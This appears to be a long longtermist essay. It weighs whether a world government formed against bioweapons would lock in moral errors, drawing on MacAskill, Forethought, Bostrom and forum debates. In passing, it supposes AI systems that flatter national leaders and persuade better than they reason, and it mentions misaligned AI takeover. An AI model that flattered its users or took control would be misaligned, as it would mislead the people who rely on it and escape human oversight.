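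Historians disagree about whether abolition depended on such people. Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), argued that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean plantations became less important to its economy. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) is closest to MacAskill's account, emphasises that many people disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it. He argues that the British movement grew out of the particular circumstances of the American Revolution and was far from inevitable.

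The philosopher Michael Plant (2023), in his book review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, finds it hard to believe that abolition would never have happened without the early abolitionists. He says he is no historian, but observes that in other movements, such as those for women's rights and animal rights, many people had the same ideas at around the same time. He expects that the early abolitionists brought abolition forward by decades, and argues that even 300 years would be a short time for a book about the next million years.

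Plant's objection weakens MacAskill's claim that a few people can change the distant future, but it strengthens the case for diversity. If many people would have independently concluded that slavery was wrong, free debate is a fairly reliable way of finding moral errors, and a government that ended such debate would do great harm. If abolition was a fluke, diversity offers less protection, because for thousands of years the world had far more independent societies than it has now, and most of them accepted slavery.

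Abolition spread partly through argument, but according to Forethought, many countries gave up slavery because Britain pressured them. A world government that opposed slavery could have ended it everywhere much sooner. But a world government formed in 1700 would almost certainly have permitted slavery, and if it had also silenced people like Lay, it might still permit slavery today.

Other moral errors may be harder to find because the victims cannot complain. Enslaved people rebelled, escaped and published accounts of their lives. Chickens can do none of this, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Companies could design digital minds that never object to servitude, even if the servitude is bad for them. Such victims depend on other people to speak for them, so political freedom alone may not be enough to expose these errors. Comparison between countries could still help, since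 a country that gave up factory farming would show the others what doing so cost.

### Who would hold supreme power

A ruler with no rivals decides whether anyone may dissent, so the argument also depends on what kind of person would become that ruler. Forethought argues that those likely to become world dictators are more likely than other people to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and to do something extremely bad, such as torturing their enemies for entertainment. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason for this in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), arguing that a totalitarian system needs people to carry out cruel orders, so unscrupulous people rise through it while those with scruples drop out.

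Several twentieth-century dictators fit this pattern. Hitler had rivals in his own party murdered in 1934. Stalin's Great Terror killed about a million people between 1936 and 1938, and Pol Pot urged his followers to purify the party and the army after he took power in Cambodia. Anyone less willing to kill would have been at a disadvantage against these men.

We cannot tell from these cases how strong the selection is. Forethought offers no measurements, and nobody knows how many ordinary people would behave as badly with the same power. Power may also have made the dictators crueller, in which case choosing a kind founder would not be enough.

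However, even moderate selection could matter a lot. Suppose 1% of people would use absolute power for extreme cruelty. If they are ten times as likely as others to win it, the chance that the winner is one of them is about 9%. If they are a hundred times as likely, it is about 50%.

Critics reply that a takeover using AI might depend more on technical understanding than on intrigue and a desire to dominate others. This could weaken the selection, but probably would not remove it. Many decent people with the technical means to take over the world would refuse to do so without anyone's consent. The people who built the technology would also have to keep it from politicians and generals, who may be better at winning struggles for power.

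The critics also argue that average values are not very good. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks the vast majority of people lack both the ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he discusses a survey in which a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserves eternal, unbearable pain. Results in three other countries were similar. Dai finds this so extreme that he suspects many people answered at random or that someone mixed up the results.

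If even a small part of such a result is real, an ordinary person with absolute power could be very dangerous. But if ordinary people share power, none of them has absolute power. Someone who wants to torture their enemies must overcome everyone who would object, and those enemies can defend themselves.

The selection argument is weaker against a world government founded by treaty, because its first leaders need not have won a struggle for power, but later leaders would still compete for the most powerful office in history. Forethought accepts that even a dictator might reflect at length or eventually give up power, but expects less reflection from someone who never has to justify their views to opponents.

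### When competition rewards the wrong values

Keeping power divided does not guarantee that good values will spread. Suppose ten societies make ten important moral changes in a century, five good and five bad. If the other societies adopt 60% of the good changes and 40% of the bad ones, three good changes and two bad ones spread. If bad changes make a society more powerful and the percentages reverse, two good changes and three bad ones spread. Twice as many societies would make twice as many changes, so values would improve or deteriorate faster.

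In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes scenarios in which unrestrained evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. He argues that under certain conditions the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits help future intelligent beings survive and multiply. This is a case for central control even if nobody threatens human survival.

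Farming shows how competition can make life worse. It produced more food from the same land, so farmers could outnumber hunter-gatherers and usually won fights over territory. Yet Assadi notes that early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they replaced. Nobody chose this outcome, and no authority existed to stop it.

Something similar could happen to digital minds. If companies copied the most productive minds and modified the copies to work better, the minds might gradually lose whatever did not help them work. Bostrom has suggested that this could include consciousness. In space, settlers who used all their resources for further settlement might outcompete those who did not.

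Assadi admits that modern countries keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. For example, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. But he warns that this freedom may be temporary. Countries have it now because incomes are far above subsistence and technology changes so fast that no set of practices has time to take over the world before different ones become advantageous. If growth and invention eventually slow down, competition will have much longer to eliminate disadvantageous practices.

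Assadi's three safeguards are world government, multilateral coordination and strong defence. If each has an 80% chance of arising when the others do not, there is still a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) that none will arise. If each has a 40% chance, this rises to about 22%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that dismissing the danger requires high confidence in the safeguards.

Competition can also spread good values. One explanation Forethought gives for the spread of liberal values is that industrial societies that held them did better economically. If this is right, competition has helped moral progress for as long as economies have depended on free and educated workers, but may stop helping once AI does most of the work.

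A world government could restrain competition only while it lasted and worked well. Assadi observes that even a million years of such government would cover a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable. He also cites Robin Hanson's suggestion that a government without competitors may decay, as old firms and legal systems do.

Independent groups can sometimes restrain competition themselves. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places. They drew lots for a starting place and then moved one place along each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. They were able to enforce the system themselves because a fisher could easily see whether someone else was in his place.

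Rival powers developing AI would find it much harder to monitor one another. Assadi describes a programming contest in which contestants had to write inspection software for a nuclear disarmament treaty. The software had to appear correct but give false results. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

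### Whether debate would still find the truth

Mill's argument depends on people often recognising the better side when they hear both. MacAskill tells Patel that good arguments are only a weak force in moral change. AI could weaken them further. The critics who doubt that AI would favour ruthless rulers also expect AI persuasion to replace human debate, even if power remains divided.

Dai explains why AI might persuade better than it reasons about morality. Developers train AI systems with large amounts of data or quick, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy offers little of either. The systems may therefore become very good at producing plausible ideas and convincing people of them before they are good at telling whether the ideas are true. Dai adds that people often adopt moral views to gain status. Since admitting this would lower their status, they rarely discuss it, and better arguments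 may not change their minds.

A single authority could direct propaganda at everyone, and no rival would be able to expose it. This is a reason to prefer several powers, but competing propaganda does not by itself lead people to the truth. Diversity helps only if some people escape the propaganda or get their advice from different sources. Ten countries that all relied on the same AI system for moral advice would probably share its mistakes. If each country's leader instead had an AI system that flattered them, the leaders would make different mistakes but might never discover them.

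A wise central authority might do better by organizing a moral inquiry. Forethought expects that AI could eventually let each person run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years. The authority could forbid irreversible decisions until people had studied the results. MacAskill supports a similar "long reflection", in which society relies on reason, empathy and debate before doing anything that might lock in particular values.

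Patel asks whether a long reflection could be dangerous. If our values are better than average through luck, a thousand years of further change might bring them back to the average. MacAskill replies that moral change is not completely random, since good arguments have some influence. But if that influence is weak, the long reflection would have to protect good arguments from much stronger influences, such as status and group loyalty.

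More reflection might also increase disagreement. Forethought argues that people who agree today may not have thought very far. It compares them to two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot and are still close together, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. If people's conclusions diverged, the authority would have to decide whose to accept.

Dai thinks this would require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough that everyone accepted it. Without one, a single official inquiry could spread a mistake in its method to the whole world. A wise authority would therefore want several independent inquiries with different methods, to compare their results. It could run them without giving up any power, but nothing would force it to accept an unwelcome conclusion.

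### A divided world that stops learning

A world of many powers can also fix its values permanently if defence becomes much easier than attack. Forethought notes that defenders have had the advantage before, as with castles and trenches, but new weapons always ended it. Once people have invented nearly everything they can, there may be no new weapon to end that advantage.

How space is divided could then be decisive. Letting settlers keep whatever they reached first would favour the most powerful groups, an auction would favour the richest, and a more principled method could still rest on a moral mistake. People might have to choose a method soon after an intelligence explosion, since the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it.

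Patel suggested to MacAskill that settling space would make lock-in less likely, because no ruler could control subjects millions of light years away. MacAskill agreed that settlers with different ideals could preserve their diversity for a very long time. He was more worried that one power would take control before space was settled, and put the chance of this within our lifetimes at perhaps 10%.

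But a world can keep a permanent variety of values without continuing to learn. Suppose ten territories each have a 50% chance of closing themselves to new ideas before they have learned anything. Those that close have a 10% chance of having the right values, and those that stay open have a 30% chance. On a linear view, the expected value is 20% of what is possible. A single world government with the same probabilities would have the same expected value.

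Dividing power among ten territories makes it less likely that every government closes itself to new moral arguments. If each territory has a one-in-two chance of closing and they decide independently, the chance that all ten close is about one in a thousand, compared with one in two for a single government. One open territory could keep searching for better values and might influence others through trade, but it could not persuade a territory whose rulers had arranged never to hear its arguments.

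Strong defence also protects people from competition. Before ships could reach them, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands did not have to take up farming to survive. Their isolation protected their way of life, but it meant they knew few others to compare it with. A territory in space could be equally safe from invasion and still exchange ideas with others and let people leave. If its rulers prevented both the exchange of ideas and emigration, it would have much the same faults as a world government, and no neighbour could rescue its people.

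### Diversity of values, institutions and power

The arguments for diversity support three different things: a variety of moral views, different laws for different communities, and a division of power that prevents anyone from imposing one answer on everyone. A single government could allow all the moral views and many of the different laws, but by definition it would not divide supreme power.

| What varies | How it helps people find moral errors | Main danger |
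|---|---|---|
| Values | Someone is likely to question an accepted view | Persuasive falsehoods spread, and some people want to do harm |
| Institutions | People can see how other laws and customs work in practice | Successful practices may be powerful rather than good |
| Power | Nobody can silence every critic or stop every experiment | War, arms races and competition that nobody can restrain |

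Mill's argument for free discussion supports diversity of values, and his argument for experiments supports diversity of institutions. Neither argument directly requires many independent states. Bostrom's and Assadi's worries about competition are mainly objections to dividing power, because a world government could restrain harmful competition and still let its citizens disagree.

Even so, people who lack power may find it hard to keep their institutions or their values. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy, and the US federal government put intense pressure on it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against new plural marriages. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and Forethought uses the case to show that pressure to conform can change what people believe. The change may well have been an improvement, but a government could use the same pressure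 against a minority that was right.

MacAskill favors something like a liberal constitution for the world. Strong treaties would deal with a few shared problems, such as climate change and new weapons of mass destruction, and leave people free to live in different ways. He cites the ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as an example of successful global cooperation. Patel objects that central authorities in federations tend to gain power over time even when a constitution limits them, as in the United States and the European Union. MacAskill replies that this is less worrying if the culture values moral diversity and change.

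Culture can change too, so the strength of the case for dividing power depends on how long a constitution would protect dissent if power were not divided. Suppose a world government had a 90% chance each century of continuing to allow free debate and different ways of life, and never restored them once it had ended them. It would have a 90% chance of preserving them through a danger lasting one century, but only about a 35% chance through one lasting a thousand years.

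## Whether survival should come first because it keeps options open

A world government with only a 35% chance of still allowing free debate after a thousand years may seem worth accepting if the alternative is extinction. If free debate ended, people might one day restore it, which would be impossible after extinction.

People who think survival should come first, even if survivors live under somewhat worse values, can give four reasons. Extinction is permanent, whereas past tyrannies ended. Survivors can learn and correct their mistakes. Efforts to improve values in the distant future may backfire, or their effects may fade. And people who disagree about most other things agree that humanity should not die out.

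### What survival keeps open

Option value is what someone gains by being able to decide later, when they know more. Suppose we are unsure whether humanity's future will be good. Extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives, later generations can study the question and change course. In the extreme case, they could decide to end civilisation themselves.

In an example with invented numbers, extinction is worth 0, and a surviving humanity has an 80% chance of a future worth 1 and a 20% chance of one so full of suffering that it is worth −10. Survival is then worth −1.2 on average, so it looks worse than extinction. But if people always stopped the bad future before it did much harm, that future would count as 0 instead of −10, and survival would be worth 0.8 on average.

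The argument is weakest in assuming that survival always keeps options open. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, expect most future harm to occur under indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI. These agents would make worse decisions than we could make today, so leaving the decision to them gains nothing. Agents wise and unselfish enough to give up settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly well anyway. In the example, survival is better than extinction only if people would stop more than 60% of the bad futures.

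The forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* collects several versions of this criticism. It argues that the inhabitants of a dystopia probably couldn't reflect carefully and agree to stop, because a world where people could do that would hardly be a dystopia. It also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who says that settlers who spread through space before reflecting together might be too far apart to coordinate afterwards. A philosophy thesis makes the same case in a section titled *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*.

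The criticism is most convincing for the very worst futures. Option value matters more when a mistake is moderate and the people making it would want to know. For example, a decent society that mistreated digital minds out of ignorance could find out and stop. Lukas Gloor, another critic the post quotes, accepts that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, partly because later generations may discover considerations nobody has thought of yet. But he denies that it makes preventing extinction a top priority for someone who is nearly certain that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness.

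Survivors might also use their options badly. One commenter on the post calls this "option disvalue", because people who keep their options open can still lose control and create a worst-case future. Another points out that many people endorse harsh retribution, or might accept a risk of enormous suffering for enormous benefits. This commenter would not trust careful reflection by people who started from terrible values.

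In the bioweapons case, the argument from option value counts against the world government. Without the government, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving with the choice of how free to be still open. With it, humanity certainly survives, but MacAskill and Assadi stipulate that nobody can later loosen its control, so that chance falls to zero. Even if lock-in were only a possibility, its probability would have to be below 1% for the government to preserve the choice more reliably than inaction. The government's defenders would do better to argue that a locked-in future is worth nearly as much as an open one, which is a claim about values, not about keeping options open.

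### Whether everything except extinction fades

Defenders of the government could also deny that its harm would last. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi define "persistence skepticism" as the view that the effects of every event except the extinction of human-originating civilisation eventually disappear, including those of world wars and global dictatorships. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson describes a strong intuition that the effects of our actions often disappear within years and are very likely to disappear over centuries.

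The conclusion in the bioweapons case would reverse if the regime faded. Suppose humanity could otherwise last a million years, and the regime has a 1% chance of ending in each century. It would last about 10,000 years on average, so its 5% harm would reduce the future's value by about 0.05%. The 1% extinction risk would matter twenty times as much, so the governments should accept the regime.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that this view, even if true, would support only Max-PS, their name for the rule of maximising the chance that human-originating civilisation survives. It would not support Maxipok, Bostrom's broader rule of avoiding existential catastrophe. If the effects of everything except extinction fade, there is no long-term reason to worry about other existential catastrophes, including the AI takeover that many people concerned with existential risk fear most. An AI that killed every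 human and built its own civilisation would still continue a civilisation that humans began, so Max-PS gives little reason to work on AI alignment.

This is a good answer to anyone who defends Maxipok by saying that values fade, but it doesn't dispute that they fade. MacAskill and Assadi argue against this by saying that AI-enforced institutions and the division of space could make some arrangements last as long as civilisation does.

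Sceptics answer that the case for improving values then depends on a lock-in event that may never happen. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised this concern in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. He suggested that extinction is "sticky" in a way that values are not, and asked whether the case therefore needs significant confidence that lock-in will come soon. MacAskill said he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he had not thought about it much.

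The probability that this particular regime becomes permanent is a more useful figure for the bioweapons case. With the numbers above, the expected loss exceeds the 1% gain only if that probability is more than about 19%. People may disagree about the world government only because some think the probability is higher than this and others think it is lower.

Hutchinson thinks advanced AI could raise or lower the chance of lock-in. It might make rulers immortal, but new technology has repeatedly upset the balance of power and undone what earlier rulers built, and AI would bring unusually rapid change. She doubts that her intuition about fading is reliable in a world so unlike the present one.

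A commenter on her post, Vasco Grilo, objects that a change can be permanent even if the actions that caused it only made it happen sooner. If the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens became permanent, he thinks campaigners would still have brought it forward by only three to ten years, because the cages would have disappeared eventually. Refusing a bad world government might likewise protect people for only a century, if another regime would have imposed similar values after that. Grilo's point is weaker where the outcome depends on who acts first, since a different founder might have locked in very different values.

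Ben Millwood argued in another reply that the benefit of survival can fade too, unless the danger later falls to a very low level. If humanity faces a 10% risk in every later century, it has only about a 0.5% chance of lasting another 5,000 years. The regime would probably outlast humanity. Its 5% harm would affect about 92% of a short future, reducing that future's total value by about 4.6%, so the governments should refuse the regime after all. The argument from fading helps the case for survival only if humanity can expect a very long future.

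People who expect extinction risk to fall usually think that settling space will protect humanity from any single disaster. Millwood replies that distance might also preserve ideas and social structures. He still considers it reasonable to believe that survival can become permanent and values cannot, but this belief needs a separate argument.

### Agreement and neglect

Preventing extinction has many more potential supporters than any plan for the distant future. US agencies pay roughly $10 million to prevent one death. During the symposium, MacAskill used this figure to estimate that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to make a catastrophe that kills all of them a tenth of a percentage point less likely. Other participants doubted that a figure meant for small safety decisions could support this estimate. Toby Tremlett, who hosted the debate, noted that the government would spend far more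 than $10 million per life on a few hostages and probably less on some cheap ways to save lives.

MacAskill argues that if the public will increasingly demand protection from extinction as the dangers become clearer, an additional person or dollar may achieve more elsewhere. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he observes that hardly anyone cares whether people thousands of years from now are making a subtle moral mistake, so society could be heading for one and do nothing about it.

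Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, told Tremlett's symposium that he roughly regards attempts to change the long-term future as power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified. He expects less conflict over plans that would redistribute power only in the distant future. Powerful people will fight over resources they want now, but few are trying to control what happens that far ahead.

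Neither point gives much support to a world government. Its purpose might be popular, but people who want humanity to survive would still disagree about who should run it. A single donor has reason to fund neglected work, but governments deciding how to protect everyone control most of the relevant resources and cannot assume that somebody else will deal with the bioweapons.

### Whether anyone can improve the distant future

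In *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, a forum user reports a comparison in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving future achieves 10% of the best feasible value, so the expected value is 8%. Guaranteeing survival raises this to 10%. Making every surviving future perfect raises it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Improving surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

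The comparison measures how much there is to gain, but not whether anyone can gain it. MacAskill concedes that if his argument fails, it fails on tractability. David Manheim (2025) argues in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that it does. He says we know the most plausible causes of extinction and have some ways to make them less likely, if only by not building the things that would kill us. But in his view, we do not know which futures are possible if we survive, and there is no single thing we could change to control how good they are. Most attempts to help would do good in some futures and harm in others, and we cannot tell which futures are more likely. He adds that no one has successfully guided a complex civilisation over thousands of years.

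Nick Laing replied with a list of movements that changed the future for the better, including abolition, women's suffrage and the campaign for free HIV treatment. He largely agrees with Manheim, though, because these movements succeeded by changing laws and norms in their own time. They are good evidence that people can improve values for decades or centuries, but little evidence that the improvements would last a million years.

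John's more ambitious answer was that people could build very powerful AI agents with well-understood goals that changed only in predictable ways, and that these agents would then determine what happened everywhere within reach. Derek Shiller made the more general point that technology may let people design institutions that keep pursuing their original goals. Manheim objected that building such AI agents requires solving alignment first. Without much more progress, he said, powerful agents with simple goals would guarantee a really bad outcome, almost certainly including human extinction.

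John's method could steer the distant future, but only by locking something in. Anyone who used it would be betting that their current values, or their method for improving them, were good enough to last. Making the future easier to improve in this way also makes it easier to ruin.

MacAskill is more hopeful about ordinary research. A decade ago, he thought that work on AI takeover was probably intractable, and there were very few places to do it. Research, scientific progress and new organisations have since made it tractable, and he expects that some kinds of work on better futures could become tractable too. Early pessimism can be wrong, but researchers on AI takeover can test their ideas on existing systems, whereas nobody can observe whether a reform is still working in a million years. Michael St Jules, another guest, suggested a different advantage of work on better futures. Humanity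 either goes extinct or does not, so one person is very unlikely to make the difference, while a small improvement in the values that people later lock in may be easier to achieve.

Manheim's objection applies differently to governments deciding whether to create the world government. They can refuse without being able to steer the future, but to have a reason to refuse, they must predict that the world government would make the future worse. Manheim's doubts about prediction apply to that too. If nobody can tell whether the world government's long-run effects would be good or bad, the expected loss from creating it may be close to zero, and even a small reduction in extinction risk would be worth having.

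### If surviving futures are bad on balance

All these comparisons assume that survival is good, which some people doubt. Brauner and Grosse-Holz test the assumption by imagining that humanity spreads life as it is today across other planets. For every human, there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders. Most small animals die a painful death soon after birth. When they weight each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, their model gives a positive total, mainly because of happy humans. The total becomes negative if they use the square root of that number instead, because small animals then count for more.

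Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about what future people will want. People with powerful technology will mostly create things they value. We would value some of these things too and be indifferent to others. Future people are very unlikely to value exactly what we consider bad. On most of the moral views Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider, this makes the future good in expectation. But suffering can also be a by-product, as it is in factory farms, which nobody designed in order to hurt animals.

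The result also depends on how much more suffering counts than happiness. Pessimists worry especially about s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Forethought's work on better futures sets these risks aside. Moorhouse explains in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill did this to keep the argument focused, and that they do not think negative futures are very unlikely or unimportant.

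St Jules reaches a similar position for a different reason. He wants future people to have good lives if they exist, but doesn't think that bringing them into existence benefits them. On his view, extinction harms the billions of people it kills, while bad values could harm far more descendants. He would therefore give more weight to how survivors live than to whether humanity survives. His view leaves out the long-run loss from extinction but still counts the long-run loss from a bad government. The view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone in particular leaves out both.

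Mogensen argued against treating new happy lives as neutral. The table shows how well off each person is, with a dash for people who never exist.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 7 | – |

B and C seem equally good, because each has three people at the same levels. D is better than C, since it contains the same people with a higher total. (Mogensen gave Cara 6 in D, which makes the totals in C and D equal, so the table uses 7.) D must then be better than B. If B were better than A, D would be better than A too. But D differs from A only because Cara exists and is happy, which is supposed to be neutral. So B cannot be better than A, even though B replaces a miserable life with two good ones. Mogensen finds this absurd and rejects neutrality. St Jules found the example compelling, but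 took it as a reason to doubt that there is a single ranking of outcomes.

Even people who expect more suffering than happiness generally do not favour extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give several reasons. Another species, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might settle space instead and cause more suffering than humans would. The universe may already contain suffering that only a surviving humanity could relieve. Measures against extinction also tend to prevent smaller catastrophes and promote peace and cooperation, which make later disasters of every kind less likely. Matthew Rendall adds, in a comment on Hutchinson's post, that if wild animals mostly suffer, a disaster that killed only humans might be the worst outcome, because it would remove the animals' best chance of help.

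Improving the futures in which humanity survives is also much easier to agree on, because optimists and pessimists can both support it. Any attempt to let humanity die out would be monstrous on nearly every moral view other than the pessimist's, and wrong even on that view if whatever replaced humanity were worse. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* draws this conclusion and rejects the suggestion that anyone consider raising extinction risk.

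For a pessimist, whether to support the world government depends almost entirely on how it would affect the worst futures. Suppose survival has a 5% chance of leading to a future worth −10, and otherwise leads to one worth 0.4. The average is −0.12, so removing a 1% extinction risk lowers expected value by about 0.001. A government that reduced the chance of the worst future from 5% to 4% would raise expected value by about 0.1, and one that increased the chance to 6% would lower it by the same amount. Pessimists might therefore support a government that reliably prevented wars and threats of mass torture, and oppose one that left nobody able to stop a future dictator.

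### How opinion shifted in 2025 and 2026

The symposium was part of a week in March 2025 when forum users voted on whether an extra unit of effort should go towards preventing "our" extinction or towards improving the futures in which we survive. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) set out the statement they voted on, with a footnote defining "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life. Much of the disagreement depended on this definition.

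MacAskill distinguished human extinction from total extinction, in which no intelligent life from Earth remains. By this standard, most work on AI safety concerns who controls the future, because a hostile AI would survive. Moorhouse put the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1%. MacAskill thought there was perhaps a 1–5% chance of passing the point of no return, for example through a pandemic after which no other species ever developed technology. Mogensen considered that case especially serious because he doubted that evolution would produce a culture like ours again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, estimated about a 90% chance that AI would wipe out all life on Earth without a global moratorium. He did not expect such an AI to count as life or to matter morally.

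Colbourn also thought superintelligence was more than 70% likely within five years, which would leave too little time for work on values to have an effect. John assumed for the sake of argument that extinction was 90% likely and that the best futures were 1,000 times better than ordinary surviving ones. If an ordinary future is worth 1, preventing extinction raises the expected value from 0.1 to 1, while making any surviving future the best possible raises it from 0.1 to 100. On these numbers, preventing extinction is the better use of effort only if it is about 111 times easier than improving the surviving futures (John said ten times). He called the figure of 1,000 "super arbitrary". In practice he spends more on reducing extinction risk, partly because he doesn't want to die in his thirties.

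By 2026, more people were arguing for MacAskill's side. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer who now works for Forethought, wrote in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026) that its essays had dramatically changed his mind about what was most worth doing. That April, the forum devoted another week to the essays (Tremlett, 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*).

A month later, Hutchinson asked why longtermists had turned towards dangers such as extreme concentration of power. She cited three recent developments. AI systems understand human wishes better than many people expected, so takeover by an AI with alien goals seems somewhat less likely. AI has progressed too fast for governments to keep up, but slowly enough for ambitious people to see what they could gain by controlling it. And the US government has become less respectful of the separation of powers and more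 hostile to safety laws. She also suspected social causes, since many people who find extinction implausible do worry about concentrated power, which gives campaigners an incentive to emphasise that danger. She now gives such dangers somewhat more priority, but worries that she may be following fashion.

MacAskill replied that the chance of an event that would stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars was below 1% by 2100. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully changed the long-term value of civilisation at over 50%, and somewhat lower if the change had to be predictable. He also reported a survey of 16 people at a summit on existential security that February. Out of nine problems, they ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. He estimated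 that people in this community still devoted ten to a hundred times as much money and labour to AI safety as to preventing humans from seizing power with AI.

The same measures often serve both priorities. Hutchinson mentions pausing AI development and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, either of which could reduce the danger of both extinction and tyranny. The priorities conflict over a measure like the world government, which reduces the danger of extinction but increases the danger of tyranny.

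One reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* questioned whether anyone should aim at a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching one to sailing to a small island, which they expect humanity will probably miss. The reader would rather improve the ship, so that society keeps improving even if it never reaches the island. By that standard, a world government that began with fairly good values could still do great damage if it left people unable to notice that they were off course.

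## Protective measures that leave values open to change

A society can correct its mistakes only if people notice them and still have the power to act. Some measures against extinction barely affect that power, while a world government with universal surveillance could end it. Governments choosing between measures therefore need to know how much each one reduces the risk, who gains power from it, how many people it places under surveillance, and how easily later generations could undo it. The table gives rough judgements.

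| Measure | Risk it could remove | Who gains power | Whom it watches | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Much of the risk from amateurs, little from skilled groups | Whoever writes the list of dangerous sequences | Buyers of DNA | Easy |
| Vaccines, masks and air filters | Much of the risk from natural and deliberate outbreaks | Almost nobody | Nobody | Easy |
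| Early detection of outbreaks | A good deal, if people act on the warning | Health officials, mainly in emergencies | Whole towns, without naming anyone | Easy |
| Universal surveillance | Most attacks by private groups, if it works | Those who run it | Everyone | Very hard |
| One national AI project | Unclear, because rival countries may speed up | One government, perhaps one leader | AI researchers and large computing centres | Very hard once it is far ahead |
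| One multilateral AI project | More, if the members can afford to pause | The largest member and its partners | The same, in every member country | Hard once it is far ahead |
| Several AI developers under common rules | A good deal, if the rules bind | Regulators and large companies | The same | Easier, because rivals remain |

### Defending against an engineered pathogen

Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus usually needs its DNA, and most laboratories buy DNA from specialised companies. In 2018 a Canadian team described rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox believed extinct, from fragments bought by mail order. These companies are therefore well placed to stop an attack by comparing each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checking that the customer is a genuine researcher. Such screening affects only people who buy DNA, and it reveals nothing about their politics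 or friends.

An attacker might get round DNA screening by using a company that does not screen, splitting an order between several companies, or making the DNA on a benchtop machine. Governments could require every company and every machine to screen, but this would make the list of flagged sequences more powerful. Publishing the list would show attackers what to make. If it were kept secret, outsiders could hardly criticise it, and a government might use it to block research it disliked.

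Early detection involves monitoring more people but collecting less information about each of them. Health agencies can sequence the genetic material in a city's wastewater and look for an unfamiliar sequence that is becoming more common. One sample mixes traces from thousands of people, so it can show that an outbreak has begun without identifying who is ill.

The threat to freedom comes from what officials do after they detect an outbreak. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou restricted the movements of more than 1,300 bank customers by turning their Covid health codes red. The customers had been trying to protest about frozen deposits. Officials could do this because the health code app controlled where each named person went, a power that wastewater samples would not have given them.

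Vaccines threaten freedom much less, but even one developed quickly may come too late. Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested Covid vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Masks and air filters work against pathogens that nobody has identified yet, so governments can have them ready before an outbreak.

In the bioweapons case, the extinction risk without these measures is 1%. If screening stops half of all attempts and the other defences prevent three quarters of the rest from causing extinction, the risk falls to 0.125%. By the break-even rule, a world government that eliminated the remaining risk would then be worth forming only if it reduced the future's value by less than 0.125%.

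That calculation assumes that the same attackers do not defeat every defence. A skilled group with its own DNA machine might also design its pathogen to evade vaccines. If such groups account for half of the original risk and the measures do nothing to stop them, a risk of about 0.56% remains. This is the strongest argument for more surveillance, but it supports inspecting laboratories that own the equipment before monitoring everyone with microphones. Universal surveillance adds little protection against amateurs whom cheaper measures would stop, and a state that runs it can exempt its own weapons laboratories.

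### Technology that favours the defender

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a general argument for such measures in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, including protection against disease, better computer security and tools for judging whether information is true. He calls this "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

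Buterin's idea resembles Bostrom's differential technological development but adds a political argument. When attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may become their ruler, whereas easy defence lets small communities look after themselves. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people to govern themselves.

Following this advice does not require control of the world. A city can filter its air without asking other cities, and a donor who pays for the filters gains no authority over the people who breathe the air. If the project fails, it wastes money but does not put anyone in power.

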